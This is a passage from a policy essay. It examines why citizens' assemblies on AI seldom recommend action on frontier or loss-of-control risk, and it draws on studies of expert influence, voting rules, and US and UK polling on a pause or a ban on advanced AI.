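Muradova and colleagues found that assemblies were more likely to recommend a proposal if several experts had repeated it. If that holds for AI, a single talk on loss of control in a crowded programme may do little to produce a recommendation, even if members find it gripping. Several speakers would have to ask for the same measure, which is a lot to expect when advocates of action are divided between compulsory testing, treaties and a pause.

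Müller and colleagues also cite a study that looks more reassuring. In assemblies on Covid-19 measures, the experts' academic field had no influence on how opinions changed. But by the end, every member had heard from medical, legal and social experts. The finding is therefore about the order and emphasis of viewpoints, and we can't infer from it what happens when a viewpoint is missing.

*Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?*, Newig's review of 92 empirical studies, is the widest survey of the evidence. He found substantial evidence that expert input influences recommendations, though he doesn't regard that as a fault in itself. Experts frame the issue, members defer to their authority or lack the knowledge to challenge them, and facilitators filter what passes between experts and members. These effects are stronger when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or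 organisers choose experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. When members had more time, heard competing experts and worked with neutral facilitators, they reinterpreted what the experts told them and reached their own judgements.

An assembly on AI is at a disadvantage because the subject is technical, and time is often short. The Swiss members had four days to cover all of AI, while the Irish members met at weekends over more than a year. On the choice of experts, Roberts and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 assemblies and similar bodies in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*. They found that organisers take great care to recruit a representative group of citizens, and recommended open reporting on how organisers find and select witnesses too.

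Organisers do check their materials. For the forum on AI agents, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the outside reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions, and some reviewers also served as experts in the live sessions. Such a review can catch a one-sided account of a subject in the papers, but it is much less likely to catch a missing subject, because leaving a subject out doesn't look like bias towards anyone. Members' own ratings have the same weakness. The Swiss members gave their hosts high marks for neutrality, and they were well placed to judge whether the speakers were fair, but not to notice that the organisers had never invited a particular speaker.

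### What a government can do about it

Assembly members tend to write recommendations for the people who can act on them. A similar pattern appeared after a one-day event at the Edinburgh Futures Institute, where 99 stakeholders, rather than citizens chosen by lot, discussed data and AI. In its report on the event, the University of Edinburgh made recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments on skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight.

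The Swiss members addressed each proposal either to society or to policymakers, and two of the new bodies they asked for, the AI office and the cybercrime task force, were to be federal. Only three of their proposals, on research, recognition of the label for human work, and copyright, reach beyond Switzerland. Trust may also have led members to focus on national measures. In the EPFL AI Center's survey, 42 per cent of respondents had high trust in the Swiss authorities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 27 per cent for international organisations such as the United Nations.

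National proposals are poorly suited to frontier risk, because a system that one country bans could still cause harm there from another. A Swiss member who feared loss of control over AI might reasonably have decided that the Swiss government could do little about it and that the assembly's time was better spent on retraining workers.

This is only a tendency. A national government convened the Belgian panel, yet the panel asked for global agreements on AI, probably because its remit was about Europe and invited members to look beyond their own country. National governments also have some power over frontier risk, since they can require tests before a company sells a model to their citizens. The global assembly that Landemore proposes would be independent of national governments, so its members would not be thinking about one country's powers, but it would have no government of its own to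 carry out its recommendations.

### Harms that members have met

People may prefer to deal with harms they know. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) describes "existential fatigue", in which people overloaded with information disengage from risks that seem remote and put them off in favour of daily concerns. It is a position paper, so the idea is best treated as a hypothesis. The paper also suggests the opposite, that the scale of a threat to human existence could force societies to ask how much of that risk they are willing to accept.

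The Swiss figures don't fit a simple version of the hypothesis. Respondents were slightly more worried about uncontrollable AI than about job losses, and only about a third thought AI likely to replace or deeply transform their own job within five years. Yet the assembly gave work its own heading, while none of its proposals dealt with uncontrollable AI. If worry alone had shaped the recommendations, the two topics would have received about equal attention.

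Familiarity may matter more at the drafting stage. Most people know roughly what a government does about unemployment, such as paying benefits, funding retraining and collecting taxes. Members who want to write a proposal on work can adapt existing institutions, but those who want to stop AI from escaping human control have to work out what to ask for. This is a guess, but it would explain why people who readily express a worry in a questionnaire don't turn it into a recommendation. The Swiss groups also had to phrase their issues so that people who had not attended would understand them, a sensible rule that favours familiar issues.

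How organisers open an assembly can strengthen this tendency. On the first morning in Lausanne, members told one another how they currently used AI. The Belgian panel began by trying out existing applications. These are good ways to relax people who think they know too little to be there, but they also introduce AI as a tool.

Witnesses can make some harms more vivid than others. Müller and colleagues found that the Irish members reacted to first-hand accounts as strongly as to academics, and recommended inviting more practitioners and representatives of organisations. An assembly on AI could hear from an illustrator who has lost commissions or a woman whose face appeared in a deepfake, but no witness could describe human extinction from experience.

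### How grouping and voting remove a shared worry

Most assemblies end with a short list of recommendations, and the way they shorten it can remove a concern that most members share if they disagree about priorities. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that most Americans want policy action on AI but few agree on what should come first.

In an invented example, which does not use the Swiss voting rule, forty members each have three votes to spread across eight issues. Twenty-five members fear loss of control, but only six put it in their top three, so it gets 6 of the 120 votes. The other seven issues average about 16 votes each.

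| Issue (invented figures) | Members who call it a serious worry | Votes, at three per member |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 34 | 21 |
| Deepfakes | 31 | 17 |
| Jobs | 27 | 20 |
| Loss of control | 25 | 6 |
| Schools | 22 | 18 |
| Bias | 20 | 13 |
| Health care | 19 | 14 |
| Copyright | 12 | 11 |

If the assembly keeps only five issues, it keeps privacy, jobs, schools, deepfakes and health care. Loss of control ranks last, although more members worry about it than about schools or health care. Members hold the same views in both columns.

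The vote is a fair answer if the sponsor asked for priorities, since thirty-four of the forty members thought at least three other issues deserved attention first. But a minister who reads the resulting list of five issues cannot tell whether an issue left off it worries 25 members or none. A vote of this kind also counts how many people place an issue near the top without recording how bad they think the harm would be, and the argument for acting on frontier risk depends heavily on how bad it would be.

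Real opinion may not drop off so steeply. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI came third among the Swiss survey's six policy priorities, and at that rank it would have survived a cut from eight issues to five. But the survey's organisers had put the item on the list, whereas the assembly members wrote their own list after two days of talks on other aspects of AI. If the same people would pick an item from a list but not add it to one, the speakers and the agenda explain more of the Swiss result than the voting does. The forty assembly members may also have differed from the 734 survey respondents.

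Grouping concerns under broader headings can change them without removing them. The European panel on democratic resilience discussed AI and technological sovereignty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. In its recommendations, those subjects appeared under a heading about information and online safety. Something similar may have happened in Lausanne, where the fifth issue was responsible practices "for AI users". If the assembly merged a group's worry about dangerous systems into that issue, the worry would have become a matter of how people should use AI. The organisers don't say whether this happened.

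Frontier risk can also miss out because its votes are split among several clusters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts gave their judgements over several rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds. For 18 of 24 AI risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10 per cent, where a catastrophe might mean more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. With so many risks causing concern, assembly members could easily put AI-assisted weapons, attacks on power grids and loss of control into separate clusters. In a vote like the one in the table, three clusters with eight votes each would all miss the cut, though together they would have had more votes than privacy.

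### Perhaps members were not persuaded

Members may also have heard the case for frontier risk and found it unconvincing or not urgent. Experts disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99 per cent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. A balanced programme would include people from both camps, and a member who remained undecided after hearing them could reasonably vote for retraining.

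This explanation assumes that members heard the argument and rejected it. In the Swiss case, however, the organisers name no speaker who came to make it, though some members had probably come across it in the news.

Kestin and Soares have some evidence on how people respond to the case for catastrophic AI risk. At their Harvard event, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. Among all 89 people, 61 per cent gave the same answer before and after.

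This counts against the idea that newcomers dismiss the argument. But the audience had chosen to come, the only speaker represented one side, and the researchers mention that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates. The event is also a poor guide to how people would rank frontier risk. Respondents were asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so they could agree without giving up other priorities, whereas an assembly member with three votes has to leave some out.

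In the 2025 survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but it is just as possible that worried people choose to read about it. At Harvard, how much people had already heard made no significant difference to their estimates before the talk.

An assembly's own records could often show which explanation is right, if the organisers kept and published them.

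| Explanation | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|
| The remit excluded the subject | Facilitators ruled it out of scope, or no one had reason to raise it |
| The speakers left it out | Members report concern privately, but there was no talk on it and few questions |
| Members thought it was beyond their government | Members raised it, then passed it to the EU or the United Nations |
| Members preferred familiar harms | A speaker covered it and members stayed worried, but no group drafted a proposal |
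| The vote removed it | It reached the long list, and many worried members gave it few votes |
| Members were not persuaded | A speaker covered it, concern stayed low or fell, and members gave reasons for doubting the danger |

Several explanations could be true of the same assembly. To get a firmer answer, a convenor could recruit several groups from one lottery, give them the same remit, and randomly choose which groups hear a session on frontier risk with an advocate and a critic. If the groups that heard the session made recommendations on frontier risk and the others did not, hearing the speakers caused the difference. If both sets of groups left it out, and members who heard the session became less worried, they were probably not persuaded. The test would need many groups, because forty people who deliberate together produce one verdict, and two verdicts can differ by chance.

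The Swiss organisers may be able to run an easier check. All forty members answered the question about uncontrollable AI before they met, and 39 completed a questionnaire at the end. If the second questionnaire repeated that question and the organisers can match each member's answers, they could see whether members stopped worrying or stayed just as worried but left the risk out of their proposals.

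## Do recommendations on jobs, bias, privacy or national competitiveness work against frontier safety?

When an assembly ranks jobs or privacy above frontier risk, frontier safety campaigners lose some favourable publicity. Whether they lose anything else depends on what the higher-ranked recommendations would do if a government carried them out. Most of what assemblies have asked for so far would help frontier safety a little or make no difference. The exception is a call to develop AI faster, or under lighter rules, to keep up with other countries.

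### What six typical recommendations would do

The Swiss proposals, from a federal AI office to public money for research, are typical of what assemblies request.

An AI office would help if lawmakers gave it authority over the developers of the most capable models and staff who could test them. An office with narrower duties would still have some value, because a later government could widen them without having to create a new institution. But an office can also exist mainly to promote AI. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, complains in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that the UK government has put adoption ahead of safeguards. Her example is the "sandbox", a controlled setting in which businesses test products under exemptions from the rules. An office that spent its time on sandboxes would not improve frontier safety.

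Recommendations for independent audits overlap most with what safety advocates want. Someone auditing a recruitment tool for bias compares its decisions about different groups of applicants, usually after an employer has started using it. Someone evaluating a frontier model tries to find out before release what it can do, including things its developer never intended. The skills differ, but both need a legal right to examine the system and a regulator who will act on what they find. If only the employers and hospitals that use AI have to submit to audits, the companies building the most capable models may never be audited. At the London march, Real Media reported, the digital economy lecturer Rachael Kent called for well-resourced regulators to audit algorithms and impose real penalties. She was talking about health misinformation, but the companies she had in mind include some that build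 frontier models.

A levy on firms whose AI destroys jobs would do little to help or hinder frontier safety. It would make some uses of AI more expensive, which might slightly reduce the income that pays for larger models, but it wouldn't affect a dangerous system that put nobody out of work. The drawback for safety advocates would be political. Industry would fight the levy, officials would have to work out which job losses AI had caused, and a government might use up goodwill it needed for compulsory testing.

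Data protection is also close to neutral for frontier safety, with one conflict. The Belgian panel wanted the EU to be able to check training data, and a safety regulator could use the same right of access. But AI companies catch people trying to build weapons or break into computer systems partly by monitoring what users type, so strict limits on reading or keeping those conversations would make these people harder to catch.

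Labels on AI-generated content or human-made work wouldn't make a powerful AI system easier to control. They would require little, apart from the time it takes to draft and pass even a small law.

Public funding for national AI research is the recommendation most likely to speed up development, depending on what researchers do with the money. The Swiss members asked for research and development funding without specifying safety research. In a country far from the frontier, that funding might pay for hospital software or small open models and have almost no effect on the most capable systems. Funding for safety research would help. Large public computing centres are harder to classify because academics can use them to study how models fail, but companies can also use them to train bigger models.

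An assembly could rank loss of control near the bottom of its list and still recommend an office and an audit regime that campaigners would welcome. A low rank may not mean much, because experts also spread their concerns widely. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each chose the three of 24 risk areas that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 per cent, and dangerous capabilities came joint fourth, chosen by 21.6 per cent. Random choices would have given each area about 12.5 per cent.

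### Shared institutions or limited attention?

Some advocates think this overlap should be the basis of a political alliance. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that biased software and possible human extinction have the same source, a few AI companies that can make decisions affecting everyone with no oversight. If so, people who disagree about which harm is worse can still agree to curb the companies, slow or halt their research and expose it to public scrutiny. The essay cites solar geoengineering as a precedent, saying that smaller coalitions have held back the technology for at least a decade. The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared source to a shared remedy. A law against biased recruitment software, for example, curbs a company without affecting how powerful its next model will be.

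*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests a different link, which is that harms from existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, people who have given up telling real videos from fake ones might ignore an official warning in an emergency. If this is right, a recommendation against deepfakes also helps frontier safety to some extent, but the paper leaves estimating how much to later research.

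Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, makes a more practical case in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He expects the US Congress to legislate on AI one way or another, and thinks the law will reflect whichever organised groups take part. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but would use children's safety and data centres as "side roads" to that issue.

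Some evidence suggests that everyday concerns move people more than existential risk does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The researchers conclude that campaigning on everyday harms would create public demand for structural measures to reduce AI risks.

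The researchers did not test that conclusion. People who respond to a message about jobs may want a levy and no testing of frontier models. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected them with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The other side thinks attention and political capital are too scarce to share. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. According to Transformer, he worries that a movement that tried to satisfy everyone would drop existential risk, and that it could squander what he sees as the field's main assets, expert credibility and vague public support for regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask supporters not to package other AI issues with superintelligence in *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on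 the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a coalition will fall apart if everyone in it has to agree about AI art and drone warfare first.

In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI recalls experts advising the group to concentrate on "current issues" because politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. Alfour writes that after short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, ControlAI concentrated on superintelligence and extinction. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign. This shows that a narrow message can work on politicians in private briefings, but not that a broader one would have done worse. Assembly members are also in a different position from lawmakers whom a campaigner is trying to persuade.

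An assembly's report is the kind of package Yudkowsky and Soares want to avoid, because if it covers loss of control at all, it does so alongside school lessons and copyright. But a minister can usually adopt one recommendation and ignore the rest, and people can support audits without supporting a levy.

A reader who commented on the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argued that halting the development of more capable systems would ease many present harms, or at least allow time to deal with them, but that remedying those harms needn't stop development. Someone who thinks bias is the real problem can be satisfied with a less biased model and let the companies carry on building. An assembly could likewise propose a sensible remedy for every harm it discussed and leave the development of more powerful systems unchanged.

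How much crowding out this causes depends partly on how a government legislates. The UK Labour Party promised at the 2024 election to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Eighteen months later it had proposed no AI bill, Parker writes, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" in favour of legislating area by area. Under Kendall's approach, each recommendation needs its own place in the parliamentary timetable, and those at the top of an assembly's list are more likely to get one. Under a single broad bill, such as the one Parliament's human rights committee has since called for, public support for independent audits could also help a clause on frontier testing to pass, so a low ranking would hurt safety advocates much less.

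### What experiments show about distraction

Researchers have mostly studied the opposite effect, whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Critics complained that it did. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that complaint on 10,800 people in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the writing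 style consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. The p-value in brackets is an estimate of how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

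| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 on a 5-point scale (0.01); +0.31 on a 10-point scale (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 on a 5-point scale (0.22); +0.14 on a 10-point scale (0.56) |
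| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (0.37) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (0.051) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was that immediate harms seemed to matter less to participants in the second experiment. That effect narrowly missed statistical significance and did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

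This result offers safety advocates little reassurance, because Hoes and Gilardi tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Advocates fear the reverse, that an assembly that hears about jobs and bias will care less about extinction. The effect could easily run in one direction and not the other. The study included a group that read only about immediate risks, and the article plots that group's ratings, but it has no statistical test of whether those headlines lowered concern about existential risk. The data are published, so another researcher could run the comparison.

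Even then, the answer would be partial. Participants rated each kind of harm separately and, like the Harvard audience, never had to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than hearing several days of speakers.

The experiments concern individual opinion. Even if people can worry about several risks at once, some risks could still crowd out others in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once accepted the distraction argument, has said publicly that he was wrong about both individuals and institutions. He thinks the groups working on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

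*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Narayanan and mostly agrees, but reports that the association with AI ethics has made the word "safety" so unwelcome to the US administration and many in Congress that people who want to discuss extinction struggle to get a hearing. Advocates fear this kind of harm from an assembly's broad list of recommendations, though the evidence for it is one observer's impression of Washington.

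Trends in public opinion might offer another clue, but the published accounts conflict. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey in five countries as showing that public concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach, who works at the foundation, and colleagues describe concern as steady at around 60 per cent, and cite the foundation's 2025 research among their evidence. The two accounts may come from different survey questions. Even if concern did fall, other worries need not have caused it.

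There seems to be no published experiment on whether hearing about other AI problems reduces support for frontier safety. Researchers could test this cheaply by briefing a randomly chosen half of a sample on job losses and bias, then asking everyone to divide a fixed budget between frontier safety and other AI problems.

### Competitiveness is different

A government can protect personal data and test frontier models at the same time. But a government that decides it must keep up with other countries has a reason not to test them, because testing takes time. An assembly that called for competitiveness could therefore do more damage to frontier safety than one that never mentioned frontier risk, even if its members were thinking only of jobs and exports. The Belgian panel came close to such a call when it worried that global agreements might slow Europe down.

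Recent UK surveys suggest that most people would not go that far. According to Parker, the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 1,928 adults in late 2025, and 89 per cent agreed that AI products and services should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Only 38 per cent agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. Most also backed compulsory safety testing (82 per cent) and powers to halt the use of harmful tools (89 per cent). Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey of 2,911 UK adults, likewise found a public worried about AI and keen to see it controlled.

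Campaigners have simplified the Ada Lovelace results. Real Media reported that around nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains, speed or international competition, but this merges several questions. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* says 91 per cent believe AI systems must treat people fairly, without asking them to trade anything for it. The 89 per cent figure concerns speed. The relevant figure on international competition is 38 per cent, which shows that only a minority support lighter rules, but not that nine in ten people oppose them. Some of the other 62 per cent may have had no firm view.

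The safety question was also about products on sale, and people tend to agree with statements that a survey puts to them. An earlier survey that offered a choice produced a much closer result. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, reported that 43 per cent of UK respondents wanted to move responsibly at the expense of speed, and 39 per cent wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. The two surveys also differed in sponsor and date, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, a convenor who asked assembly members whether the country should "stay at the frontier" could expect a closer vote than one who asked whether AI should be safe before it goes on sale.

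People can want national AI companies without wanting a race. In the Ada Lovelace survey, fewer than a quarter of people disagreed that the government should prioritise UK AI companies even if that meant going without more powerful foreign products. Someone who accepts weaker products in return for independence is not asking to win at the frontier. Ministers may pursue independence differently, however. The University of Cambridge's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* questions whether Britain's spending on computing, research and foreign partnerships adds up to sovereignty or only to "managed dependence", and notes that UK firms lack the anchor customers they need to grow. An assembly that asked the health service to buy British software would hardly change frontier risk, but one that asked the state to fund a British rival to the leading American models would be asking for another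 competitor in the race.

### A national assembly or a global one

Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue that power over AI lies at the global level, where the United States, the EU, India and China are competing, while national rules mostly respond to harms after they happen. They want forward-looking global regulation, with a global assembly to involve the public. Both have a stake in the idea, since Patel directs the Global Citizens' Assembly and Wilson is working to make it permanent. The assembly launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, and they expected it to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026.

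Whether an assembly is national or global might affect what it recommends. Suppose each of two countries can restrain its AI companies or let them race. Members of a national assembly might rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as both restrain, only we race, both race, only we restrain. They should then recommend restraint if they expect the other country to show it, and racing if they don't. If they put "only we race" first, they face a prisoner's dilemma and should recommend racing whatever the other country does. Members of a global assembly decide for both countries at once, so they choose between both restraining and both racing, and either ranking favours restraint.

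The example assumes that governments would follow the global assembly's decision. If they are free to ignore it, each has the same reason to race as before. Patel and Wilson acknowledge that AI is moving faster than nuclear weapons did, is more widely distributed and is less under state control, all of which would make an agreement harder to enforce. A member confident that their own country would win might also prefer a race to shared restraint, whichever assembly they sat in.

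A national assembly could make the AI race worse. A ministry that wants lighter rules could ask members how AI should strengthen the country, invite speakers from industry and defence, and get a recommendation that looks like a public mandate for speed. Judging by the Ada Lovelace figures, British members would probably resist, unless the speakers convinced them that rivals were about to pull ahead. Members could also recommend restraint on condition that other countries agree to it, which is roughly the commitment PauseAI wants from company heads.

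## Would an assembly reject a pause on frontier AI?

Polls suggest that most Americans would choose a pause over leaving AI companies unregulated, but that most would choose mandatory safety standards over a pause. An assembly might therefore back or reject a pause depending on which alternatives the sponsor let it consider. There is no well-documented case of a randomly chosen assembly voting on a pause, a moratorium or a ban on superintelligence, so any forecast has to rely on polls, a few studies of people who have heard both sides, and guesses about how members would interpret events in 2026.

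### What the pollsters asked

The survey company Verasight asked the simplest question. In the summer of 2025, it told 1,509 American adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent opposed and 17 per cent not sure. Nearly half of the supporters were only "somewhat" in favour. The question attributed the idea to experts and mentioned no drawbacks.

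The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, paid for a similar survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The pollsters reached people by text message and through an online panel (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Of those surveyed, 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

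The survey's separate question on superhuman AI also produced a figure of 64 per cent, but this combines two opinions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would allow it after confirmation that people can control it. The institute released the poll alongside a public statement it had organised against superintelligence, and it also funds Transformer's publisher.

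In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Landes' *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and that both the Senate and House versions were still in committee after the November elections.

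In a poll published on 9 September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it, with majority support among Democrats (72 per cent), independents (70 per cent) and Republicans (63 per cent). Common Dreams did not give the wording, but by its description the question combined the pause and the ban, so someone who wanted only one had to accept or refuse both. In late October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* on a study in which just over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

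Quinnipiac University, which has no stake in the result, found much less support for stopping. Its pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026 (최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*). Given four statements about what US companies should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until it is possible to evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises a poll from the same month as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

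In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred compulsory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21, and the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. The institute has a stake, since its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the institute's purpose as educating people about the need for public oversight to reduce catastrophic risk from superintelligence, but its main finding does not favour a pause.

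| Pollster or sponsor | Sample and date | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause until stronger regulations exist | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Immediate pause until developers prove safety | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful systems, or compulsory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
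| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI plus permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | One choice out of four on the pace of development | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

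These results are less contradictory than they look, because the high figures come from questions where supporting the pause was the only way to show concern. When Quinnipiac and the AI Policy Institute offered a milder option, more people chose it than chose a halt or a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, at least 29 per cent of voters preferred a ban to no rules and also preferred standards to a ban, since the two shares, 63 and 66 per cent, add up to 129.

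The institute's wording may have widened the gap, because its summary calls the ban "temporary" in one pairing and "outright" in the other. Voters were much keener on a conditional version, with 82 per cent agreeing that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. That is close to what PauseAI asks for. At least 48 per cent of the sample both agreed with that statement and chose standards over a ban, so some voters may object to the word "ban", or to a halt with no stated end.

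All of these polls are American, so campaigners in London who expect two thirds of a British assembly to start in favour are relying on figures from another country.

### When the question mentions a price

Most of the poll questions that produced large majorities for a pause did not mention its downsides. Pollsters have asked about downsides, but usually those of regulation or of caution in general.

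Most people seem willing to accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 per cent opposed it.

When asked to choose between caution and competing with China, voters favour caution more than politicians might expect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China. In an earlier survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 66 per cent supported policies that limit rapid development, but the group's analysts warned that the prospect of China taking the lead can weaken that support.

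Many people also care about both safety and competition with China. 최 reports that in the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent thought it important to compete with China and 81 per cent put safety ahead of innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats.

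None of these pollsters asked whether people would still want to stop if China carried on. "Careful" development is compatible with staying in the lead, but a pause in one country may not be. The closest evidence is a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, in which 51 per cent favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent favoured the United States acting independently. A pause that depended on an international agreement would need support from some of the second group.

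Researchers could cheaply measure how China's absence affects support for a pause by asking half of a sample about a pause and the other half about a pause that China does not join. The same method would work for the prospect of delayed medical treatments.

Specific benefits can change answers too. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults in spring 2026. Respondents were mostly sceptical about AI in war when asked a general question. When interviewers described the US military using AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group of respondents supported it. An assembly could react similarly after hearing from a patient waiting for a drug that AI might help to find.

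### From a poll majority to an assembly's vote

Members of an assembly would spend days hearing reasons to change their minds. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does a small part of this in its surveys. Before asking people for a decision, it gives them a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, checked by experts from both camps. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,202 adults surveyed between 30 July and 7 August.

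On AI systems that make important decisions about people, 59 to 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while 77 to 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79 per cent supported a compulsory government test before use, so many people evidently found both sides convincing and still chose regulation.

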